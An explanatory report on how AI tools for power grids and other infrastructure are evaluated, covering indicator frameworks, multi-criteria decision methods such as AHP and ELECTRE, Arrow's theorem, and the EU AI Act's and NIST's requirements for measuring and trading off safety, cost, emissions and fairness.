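A reviewer of Uber's one-second pause would have needed figures for false alarms, impact speeds and operator attention, and a way to reach one decision from them. For infrastructure, researchers have made more progress on the figures than on ways to decide from them. The EU research project AI4REALNET, which covers power grids, railways and air traffic, has an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

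### What the 62 indicators cover

*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) noted that there was no standard procedure for testing an AI assistant in a control room. It suggested borrowing from research on virtual assistants, where one study had measured how well people did a task, what they learned from it and how usable they found the software.

AI4REALNET's plan is broader and, according to CORDIS, covers three areas: technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human. The indicators in this table are simple examples of what an evaluator could measure in each area, not the plan's own definitions.

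| Area | Example of an indicator | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Time during which a single failure would overload a line | Hours a year |
| Scalability | Computing time per recommendation on a full-sized grid | Seconds |
| Robustness | Drop in performance when some of the input is wrong | % of normal |
| Resilience | Time until performance is back to 95% of normal | Minutes |
| Human and AI | Operators' own rating of their workload | 0 to 100 |
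| Human and AI | Wrong recommendations that operators accept | % |

To test robustness and resilience, the project uses *perturbation agents*, programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how this works for overloaded power lines. A perturbation agent changes only the data that the AI system receives, whereas the opponent in the grid competitions changed the grid itself by disconnecting lines. For example, a line might be at 95% of its limit while the system receives a reading of 70%, so the system may not act before the line disconnects.

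Robustness and resilience need separate indicators because two systems can match on one and differ on the other. Suppose two systems normally earn 100 points an hour, and false readings cut both to 60. If the first recovers after 20 minutes and the second after three hours, the first loses about 13 points and the second loses 120.

The plan also has protocols for measuring workload, trust and user experience. Trust is the hardest of these to interpret, because more of it isn't always better. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all will probably report high trust, but makes 90 good decisions, no more than the system would alone. Another operator accepts 85 of the right recommendations and two of the wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a good decision, this operator makes 93. The first operator might still rate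 the experience higher on a questionnaire, so evaluators should also count how many right and wrong recommendations each operator accepts.

Air traffic researchers rely more on expert judgement. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents on the regulator-certified simulator curriculum for trainee controllers in Britain, and expert instructors help mark the results. This gives evaluators a pass mark that the profession already accepts, but an exam designed for people may not test for mistakes that no trainee would make.

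*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) combines automatic measurements with sessions in which qualified controllers can watch an agent, question it, intervene and replay what happened. The measurements alone don't fully show whether an agent's intentions were appropriate. For example, two agents may keep the same distance between aircraft, one by planning ahead and the other by ordering a sharp turn at the last moment.

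AI4REALNET has yet to show how systems perform on its 62 indicators. *Evaluation and test protocols* sets out two validation campaigns, which are to produce all the results. In May 2026, CORDIS' list of the project's public reports and papers included this plan and a separate user study of a decision-support tool for grid congestion, but no report on either campaign. In its progress report to September 2025, the project states that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed reinforcement learning agents, "ensuring explainability and safety", but gives no result for any of the indicators.

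### A questionnaire for energy companies

E-TAI, a framework for AI in the energy sector, deals more with how developers work than with how the finished system behaves. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (Pelekis, Karakolis and colleagues, 2024) bases it on seven requirements from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In each assessment cycle, the team answers a questionnaire on every requirement, lists the main risks and chooses countermeasures. It might check whether the data represent all customer groups to improve fairness, or hire people to attack the system to test its robustness.

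Nine pilot projects applied the framework in 15 use cases while developing 19 services. Pelekis and colleagues recommend at least one full-time developer, an energy expert to supervise, and occasional help from a specialist in trustworthy AI. They call the services successful but don't compare them with services built without the framework, so its effect is unknown.

E-TAI also offers little help when requirements conflict. To protect privacy, it suggests storing household electricity data at intervals longer than 15 to 30 minutes, but a system that predicts short peaks in demand would work better with shorter intervals. E-TAI tells teams to document such trade-offs, and the EU guidelines add that nobody should develop a system whose trade-offs violate ethical principles. Neither gives a method for choosing between 15-minute and one-hour intervals.

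### What evaluations usually leave out

Most AI evaluations measure far less than either framework. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found six traditions that often develop in isolation. Researchers who run benchmarks mostly report average performance, while those who test for safety often look for the worst case. The term "capability evaluation" also varies in meaning. Regulators use it to ask whether a system is safe to release, while companies use it to ask whether the system can do a job.

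McCormack and Bendechache (2024) drew on 63 publications for *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* and found well-developed measures for fairness but much less for the other six EU requirements for trustworthy AI. The grid competitions, by contrast, measured operation in detail but did not measure fairness. Existing fairness measures won't transfer directly to grids, because most concern discrimination in predictions about people rather than how a grid operator shares out curtailment.

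Industrial users need indicators that neither group supplies. Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026) argue in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* that no existing framework covers response time, safety compliance, auditability and cost per decision together. They propose one for mine control centres. So far they have published only preliminary observations of cost and speed, and a controlled evaluation is still to come.

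Simulated tests also miss changes in how people work. Operators who check every recommendation in a two-hour trial may stop checking after a year. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore calls for measuring what happens when people use AI in their everyday work, on a scale large enough to show patterns across users and settings.

Even when evaluators measure the right things, they often report them badly. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report left out at least one setting that others would need to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9%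 of cases. The audit covers AI models in general rather than grid software, but its findings are a good reason not to trust a long table of indicators until someone else has reproduced part of it.

### Three systems and three different winners

Suppose evaluators have reliable results on four indicators for three systems that advise grid operators. The systems and numbers are invented, and lower is better in every column. "Insecure time" is how long the grid spends in a state where a single failure would overload a line.

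| System | Insecure time (hours a year) | Cost (€ million a year) | CO₂ (thousand tonnes a year) | Operator workload (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 2 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Birch | 8 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Cedar | 5 | 27 | 45 | 55 |

Removing dominated systems eliminates none of the three, because Alder is the safest, Birch is the best on everything else, and Cedar lies between them on all four indicators. This step becomes less useful as the number of indicators grows. If two systems are equally likely to be better on each of four unrelated indicators, there is a one in eight chance that one dominates the other. With 62 indicators, the chance is practically zero.

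*Minimum thresholds* are the simplest way to go further. Suppose the operator allows at most 6 insecure hours, €28 million, 50,000 tonnes and a workload of 60. Alder costs too much and Birch is insecure for too long, so only Cedar passes. Guerin and colleagues require a system to meet thresholds for safety compliance, auditability and cost per decision before it is deployed. Thresholds are easy to explain and enforce, but they don't account for how far a system is from the limit. Alder exceeds the cost limit by €2 million, and its much better safety can't make up for that.

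The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. If a panel judges safety twice as important as each of the other three criteria, and those three equally important, the weights are 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for each of the others. A panel's answers can be inconsistent. For example, it might judge safety twice as important as cost and cost twice as important as workload, but workload more important than safety. AHP measures this inconsistency so that the panel can reconsider.

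In the full method, the panel also compares the systems in pairs, which can lead to rank reversal. A fixed scale avoids this. Let 100 points stand for zero on each indicator, and no points for 20 insecure hours, €50 million, 100,000 tonnes or a workload of 100. The totals are

Alder: 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × (40 + 50 + 40) = 62.0

Birch: 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × (60 + 60 + 50) = 58.0

Cedar: 0.4 × 75 + 0.2 × (46 + 55 + 45) = 59.2

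Alder wins because its lead on safety is large. Cedar can't win with any positive weights, because the average of Alder's and Birch's points equals Cedar's on three indicators and is better on cost.

In any weighted sum, the weights and scales together imply a price, which here is €5 million for each insecure hour. A panel should therefore see the scales before it compares the criteria, and the resulting prices before it approves the weights.

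*ELECTRE*, a family of methods that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, treats criteria more like voters. In the simplest version, one system *outranks* another if two conditions hold:

- The criteria on which it is at least as good have enough combined weight, say 0.6.
- It is not worse on any criterion by more than a set amount, called the *veto*.

Here the weights count as votes, and the size of a difference matters only for the veto. Birch beats both Alder and Cedar on cost, emissions and workload, which have a combined weight of 0.6, so without a veto it outranks both and wins. Cedar beats Alder on the same three criteria.

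If the operator now sets a veto of five hours on insecure time, Birch no longer outranks Alder, because it is six hours worse. ELECTRE then produces a shortlist in which no system outranks another and every rejected system is outranked by one on the list. Here the shortlist is Alder and Birch. Cedar is rejected because Birch outranks it, and Alder stays because only Cedar, which has been rejected, outranks it.

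| Procedure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Removing dominated systems | All three remain |
| Minimum thresholds | Cedar |
| AHP weights on fixed scales | Alder |
| ELECTRE without a veto | Birch |
| ELECTRE with a five-hour veto | Alder or Birch |

Evaluators can base their choice of procedure on what they know about the indicators. Thresholds suit limits that the law or the equipment imposes, since a large saving doesn't make an unlawful system lawful. Weights suit indicators whose trade-offs people understand, such as two kinds of cost. ELECTRE is useful when people can tell which of two results is better and which gaps are intolerable, but can't say how much an intermediate gap is worth. But an evaluator who chooses the procedure after seeing the results could justify any of the three systems.

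### Arrow's theorem

Evaluators sometimes try to avoid common scales by ranking the systems on each test and combining the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't work in general. His theorem concerned voters, but tests can take their place. With three or more systems, no rule for combining rankings into an overall ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works whatever the rankings on the individual tests are.
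- If one system beats another on every test, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test decides every comparison regardless of the others.

Suppose three tests rank systems X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. X beats Y on two tests, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A rule that treats all tests and all systems alike must settle these three comparisons in the same way. Following the majority puts X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is a cycle. Going against the majority gives the reverse cycle, so the rule must treat every two-to-one split as a tie.

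But ties lead to a contradiction. If the rankings are ZXY, XYZ and XZY, X beats Z on two tests and Z beats Y on two. The rule then ties X with Z and Z with Y, so X and Y must also tie, even though X beats Y on all three tests. Arrow showed that dropping the equal treatment of tests and systems doesn't remove the contradiction, unless a single test decides the overall ranking.

Evaluators usually give up the third condition and accept rank reversal, as in the rankings of language models by average place that Gordienko and colleagues tested. ELECTRE is also prone to rank reversal. Without Birch, Cedar would outrank Alder and win. Adding Birch eliminates Cedar and puts Alder back in contention.

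Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to AI testing in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). In experiments on 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the individual tests disagreed about which models were best, the more easily trivial changes altered the overall ranking. This is a problem for infrastructure, where evaluators choose safety, cost and workload because they measure different things.

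The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. It does not cover the AHP total on fixed scales, which also uses the size of each difference. But that total requires someone to decide how many euros an insecure hour is worth, a judgment that ranking was supposed to avoid. A grid operator may not need to rank every system anyway. It often only has to know whether one candidate meets its limits and improves on current practice.

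### The case against long lists of indicators

Long lists of indicators often count the same concern more than once. Suppose an evaluator splits cost into payments to power plants, energy losses and compensation for curtailment, and each of the three systems scores the same on every part as it did on total cost. If safety still counts twice as much as any other indicator, Birch now beats Alder by 58.6 to 55.7, although neither system has changed. E-TAI has a similar overlap, because Pelekis and colleagues describe its seven requirements as equally weighted but accountability as a superset of the other six.

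Evaluators can prevent most double counting by first weighting groups of indicators, then dividing each group's weight among its members. If the three parts of cost share a weight of 0.2, Alder leads again. Grouping also makes pairwise comparison feasible, since a panel would need 1,891 comparisons to weight 62 indicators without groups.

Exact duplicate indicators don't change whether a system passes every threshold, but each additional independent threshold raises the chance that a good system fails because of measurement error. If that error gives a good system a 1% chance of failing each of 62 independent thresholds, the system has a 46% chance of failing at least one. Evaluators should therefore reserve hard limits for a few indicators and repeat any test that a system narrowly fails.

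A harder problem is that readers of an unweighted table still weigh the results in their heads. A manager who picks Alder over Birch pays about €1.7 million for each insecure hour avoided, perhaps without noticing. Evaluators can limit this by publishing the decision rule before testing and also reporting the indicators separately. They can also report how much the weights would have to change to produce a different result. Here, Birch would win if the panel thought safety less than a third more important than each of the other criteria.

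Using separate indicators can also make it unclear who is responsible for the decision. The security team approves the robustness results, the lawyers approve privacy, and each can reasonably say that somebody else approved the system as a whole. Pelekis and colleagues suggest a review board and audits, but a board can also leave responsibility unclear. It would be clearer to name one person who signs the decision and records which results were worse than the alternatives' and why that was acceptable.

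Testing on many indicators takes more time, particularly when it involves people. Running three systems through 12 one-hour scenarios with ten operators each would take 360 hours of operators' time, not counting preparation or repeated tests. Evaluators can save much of this time by simulating first and inviting operators only for systems that pass. They can also drop indicators that couldn't change the decision. For a tool that only suggests next-day schedules, 62 indicators may be too many, but a few hundred hours of testing is a small burden compared with a blackout if the system acts on a national grid without approval.

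However many indicators there are, a company has to decide whether and how to deploy the system, which is a good argument for having a decision rule. The choice is rarely all or nothing. A company could approve a system for next-day planning but not for live control, or only in summer if it performs badly at winter peaks. To set such conditions, the company has to know where the system fails.

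## What does the EU AI Act require to be measured, and who decides the trade-offs?

For some AI used in infrastructure, the EU AI Act of 2024 sets rules for deciding which test results are good enough and for recording that decision. It splits the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. When a software company sells a congestion tool to a grid operator, the company is the provider and the operator is the deployer. An operator that builds its own tool and uses it is both.

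The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay, because lawmakers set a fixed date instead of tying the deadline to the publication of technical standards. Tools already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 either way.

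### Which grid software is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the changes marked. Point 2 covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and aviation are not listed because they have their own product legislation. The Act's requirements apply to them mainly when the EU writes those requirements into that legislation.

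SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system is a *safety component* if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The 2026 amendment excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

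Software that only cuts costs may therefore fall outside the rules. Suppose a program picks the cheapest of several remedies for an overloaded line, after separate software has checked that each remedy is secure. The program's worst mistake would waste money, so it is probably not a safety component. If the program also did the security check, a mistake could overload a line, so the program would probably be a safety component.

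The European Commission's draft guidelines would narrow the category further. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system would count only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and its deployer is formally a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

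The European Commission's examples are fairly clear for roads. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while a tool that analyses traffic without changing the signals is not. The electricity examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that warns the control room of an impending outage, reasoning that the warning is one precaution among several and that a false alarm doesn't cause an outage. That addresses false alarms, but operators who have come to rely on the tool could also be unprepared for an outage it fails to predict. The Commission also excludes 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalances, though it accepts that a faulty forecast can affect grid stability.

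Based on these examples, a tool that only suggests next-day schedules, like TenneT's GridOptions, would probably not be high-risk, but software that reconfigures substations by itself within minutes probably would be. Neither answer is certain, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was due to issue the guidelines by February 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November.

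### What the provider has to measure

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks it poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them as far as technically feasible through design. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act doesn't specify who judges this, but the provider runs the process, so in practice the provider judges it first.

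The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose one fault has a 1% chance each year of cutting off 10,000 customers, and another has a 0.01% chance of cutting off a million. Multiplying probability by size gives an average of 100 customers cut off a year for both, but a provider could instead count the larger blackout as worse. The provider faces the same problem when assessing the overall residual risk, because it has to combine many hazards into one judgement.

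The provider must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, then test the system against them before release. This stops a provider from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, as long as it keeps honest records, but the Act doesn't require the provider to publish the thresholds.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric behind it in the instructions for use. The meaning of accuracy is obvious for a system that recognises heavy vehicles on a weak bridge, but less so for one that recommends grid remedies, because a remedy can be secure but expensive. The provider could measure the error in predicted line flows, the share of recommendations that are secure, or how far their cost exceeds that of the cheapest secure option. A system might do well on one measure and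 badly on another.

The choice also depends on how the provider describes the product. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its *intended purpose*, which the provider states. If the purpose is "reduce congestion costs", a system that lowers those costs performs well even if it raises emissions.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override it, and stop it in a safe state. Operators must assign this work to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The provider must assess the oversight measures, but the Act doesn't require it to count, for example, how many wrong recommendations operators accept in a trial.

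The most relevant provision for conflicting objectives is in Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to describe:

- what the system optimises for, and how much the different parameters matter
- any trade-offs it made between technical solutions for meeting the Act's requirements
- the metrics it used for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with signed and dated test reports
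- why its performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

A provider that merged cost and line loading into a weighted sum would struggle to describe "what the system optimises for" without giving the weights. The narrower duty to explain trade-offs covers conflicts between the Act's own requirements, such as when a backup model makes the system more robust but less accurate. It doesn't clearly extend to a choice between cost and emissions.

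### Limits without numbers

Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV set no numerical performance thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy, a maximum failure rate or an acceptable probability of harm. They also don't specify how far a provider may trade one requirement against another, such as accuracy for robustness. Article 9 requires only "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. The Act is more precise about record-keeping, requiring providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years.

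In the terms of multi-objective decision-making, the Act imposes a set of constraints without specifying their levels. A provider must meet every requirement, so excellent accuracy can't make up for people being unable to override the system. But the provider sets most of the levels, and the Act doesn't rank the systems that meet them all.

Leaving out the numbers is reasonable because Annex III covers water-pressure sensors, exam marking and border control, and no single accuracy figure would make sense for all of them. The weakness is that a company with a product to sell sets its own pass mark, and for infrastructure nobody else has to check it before release. Under a procedure called *internal control*, the provider examines its own quality system and documentation.

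National authorities can demand the documentation later. If they find that a system complies with the Act but still endangers people or another public interest, they can order the company to remove the risk. In Germany, the central authority for the AI Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates the grid and so should be able to recognise an unreasonable threshold for line loading. Authorities elsewhere may have less knowledge of power systems.

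Serious incidents could also reveal a badly chosen threshold, but the Act defines them narrowly. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts in itself only if it is "serious and irreversible". A six-hour blackout that operators fully repair might not count, although it would if it led to a death or serious harm to property.

### Which of the four aims the Act covers

| Aim | Main binding duties | Left open |
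| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Reduce risks to health and safety until the remaining risk is acceptable | What level is acceptable |
| Cost | None | How much to spend, subject to other laws |
| Environment | Report incidents that cause serious environmental harm | Emissions from everyday decisions |
| Fairness | Check data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, and consider effects on vulnerable groups | How to share burdens such as curtailment |

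Article 1 lists environmental protection among the Act's aims, but Article 9 doesn't include environmental harm among the risks that a provider must manage. The Act leaves it mainly to standards and voluntary codes. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards documents on reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume. Osborne Clarke found it unclear whether the 2026 amendment had deleted this requirement, but the official text only adds a paragraph to the article, so the requirement appears to survive. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct with clear objectives and key performance indicators, including for environmental impact.

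These provisions focus largely on the footprint of the AI itself, which for a grid tool is usually smaller than the footprint of the actions it recommends. In the overloaded-line example, a single decision to use the nearby gas plant instead of reconfiguring the substation added 150 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Software that uses very little electricity could still recommend the gas plant every time.

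The Act is also weaker on fairness for infrastructure than for most other high-risk uses. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. They must list the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to each, and how people can complain. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, exempts the same systems.

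The exemptions are easier to defend for a program that switches substations than for one that affects identifiable groups. Grid software rarely makes decisions about named individuals, and electricity regulators already handle complaints. But software that chooses which districts lose power first in a shortage can do more harm to people on home ventilators than many systems that require a rights assessment. Article 9 still requires the provider to consider vulnerable groups, but the operator, which knows where those people live, doesn't have to carry out the assessment.

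### One standard published, the important ones unfinished

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into something engineers can test. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the organisations missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025.

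The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with Article 17. That article requires written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management and incident reporting, and a record of which managers and staff are responsible for what.

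These procedures are useful, but a provider could follow them all and still choose a poor threshold. The presumption doesn't extend to the acceptable risk in Article 9 or the appropriate accuracy in Article 15. The standards that deal more directly with those questions were still in development in October 2026:

- prEN 18228, on risk management
- prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness
- prEN 18283, on measuring and managing bias.

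The prefix "pr" marks a draft, and drafts give no presumption of compliance. Until the final versions appear, providers have to describe their own solutions in the technical documentation. They can use the drafts as a guide, but the final text may differ.

If standards organisations miss a deadline, the Commission may instead write *common specifications*, which give providers the same presumption. The missed deadlines appear to satisfy that condition, but the Commission must also not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Because drafts are under way, it could argue either way on this second condition.

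### Can a general standard decide what is safe enough?

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for AI in general, but even the finished standards may not include the missing acceptance levels. People disagree about whether general standards can set these levels or whether each sector must set its own.

A general standard has advantages for setting methods. It can require every provider to define its metrics before testing, report uncertainty and test with faulty data. A small supplier selling to both water and electricity companies then doesn't have to learn two systems. A general standard could also stop sectors from quietly adopting weak rules. There is a precedent in medicine, where the international risk management standard ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level.

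The case for sector rules is that acceptable performance depends on what happens after an error. A 1% rate of missed warnings may be tolerable if the tool supplements an independent protection system, but disastrous if it is the only protection. Railway engineers can set failure limits per billion operating hours because they know what happens when signalling fails. A committee writing rules for all high-risk AI doesn't know the consequences of failure in each use.

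The 2026 amendment moved some products towards the sector approach. It removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly, and requires the Commission to add corresponding AI requirements to machinery law instead. For other products, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements where sector law already gives equal protection. The amendment also calls for standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together.

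But all these changes concern products covered by EU product legislation, which usually doesn't cover grid management software. European grid rules set security limits for power lines, but the AI Act doesn't task grid regulators with deciding how reliably an AI tool must keep to those limits. If the general standards don't specify the required reliability, suppliers will choose it.

Deciding what chance of a blackout is acceptable is partly a political choice. Governments or the bodies they appoint make a similar choice when they set the reliability standard for electricity shortages, but standards committees consist largely of technical experts, many from companies that will use the standards. The Act tries to address this by requiring a balanced representation of interests. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards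 for AI* (2026) called for a more open process.

Ideally, general standards would specify how to measure and report a system's errors, and energy regulators would set the acceptable level of error when a mistake could cut off customers. This would take longer than leaving the decision to suppliers, and regulators would need more staff who understand AI. But regulators already make comparable decisions about the grid and have to defend them in public.

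### The American framework

The United States has a voluntary alternative, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, resilience, privacy and fairness, and acknowledges that they can conflict.

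Like the AI Act, NIST doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, and it asks each organisation to determine and document its own. NIST covers somewhat more ground than the Act because it also asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and running AI models, though this again differs from the emissions that a grid tool's decisions cause. The largest difference is enforcement, since a European authority can demand a provider's documentation and order changes, while an American company can ignore NIST's framework unless a contract or law requires it. Reliability standards are still mandatory for American grid operators, whether or not they use AI.

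### The overloaded line on paper

Suppose a supplier sells a tool that chooses and carries out remedies for an overloaded line within minutes, and the Act classes the tool as high-risk. It picks the cheapest remedy that keeps the line within its limit after any single failure. The options are the same as before: reconfiguring the substation (99% predicted loading, €500), curtailing the wind farm (88%, €20,000) and paying the nearby gas plant (85%, €40,000).

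Suppose the errors in the tool's predictions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Reconfiguring the substation then leaves a 31% chance that the worst failure would push the line above its limit. If the supplier has decided in advance that this chance may be at most 1%, the tool must reject any remedy with a predicted loading above about 95.3%. That rules out reconfiguring the substation, so the tool curtails the wind farm instead.

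This technical setting affects all four aims. It makes the grid safer, costs €19,500, adds 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and raises the largest loss in any district from 3.0% to 3.2% of its yearly output. Better predictions, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, would change the result again, and the substation would pass the same 1% test. An inaccurate tool can therefore be safe if it leaves a wide enough margin, but people bear the added expense, emissions and lost output.

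EU electricity law allows curtailment here only if using the gas plant instead would be disproportionately expensive or unsafe. The gas plant costs twice as much. A tool that acts by itself needs a rule for whether that is disproportionate, and a programmer could easily set the rule without anyone at the grid company noticing.

| Choice | Where the supplier documents it | Who makes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
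| Keep the line within its limit after any single failure | Intended purpose | EU and national grid rules |
| Pick the cheapest remedy that passes | What the system optimises for | Supplier and operator, within electricity law |
| Allow at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit after the worst failure | Test metrics and thresholds | Supplier, unless the contract gives this to the operator |
| Stop acting when sensor readings disagree | Robustness measures | Supplier |
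| Decide who can override the tool, and how fast | Oversight measures | Supplier designs the controls, operator assigns the staff |
| Ignore emissions and district losses | Visible only as a gap in what the system optimises for | Supplier and operator, often without discussion |

In this example, it would be safer for the stop function to freeze the current layout and alert an operator, provided the operator has time to act, than to return the substation to its normal layout. A designer might assume the normal layout is safe, but it has a loading of 112% after the worst failure, so returning to it would bring back the problem the tool had solved.

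The operator is better placed than the supplier to choose the 1% threshold, because it knows what an overload on that line would do and answers to a regulator for the result. But if the operator changes the software itself, it may take on the provider's legal duties. This happens when the change is a *substantial modification*, meaning that the original assessment didn't foresee it and that it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

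The supplier can avoid this by making the threshold adjustable from the start. It could test the tool at every setting from 0.1% to 5%, document the results, and show the operator how each setting affects spending, emissions and curtailment. The operator's own staff could then decide to tighten the margin before a storm and accept those effects.
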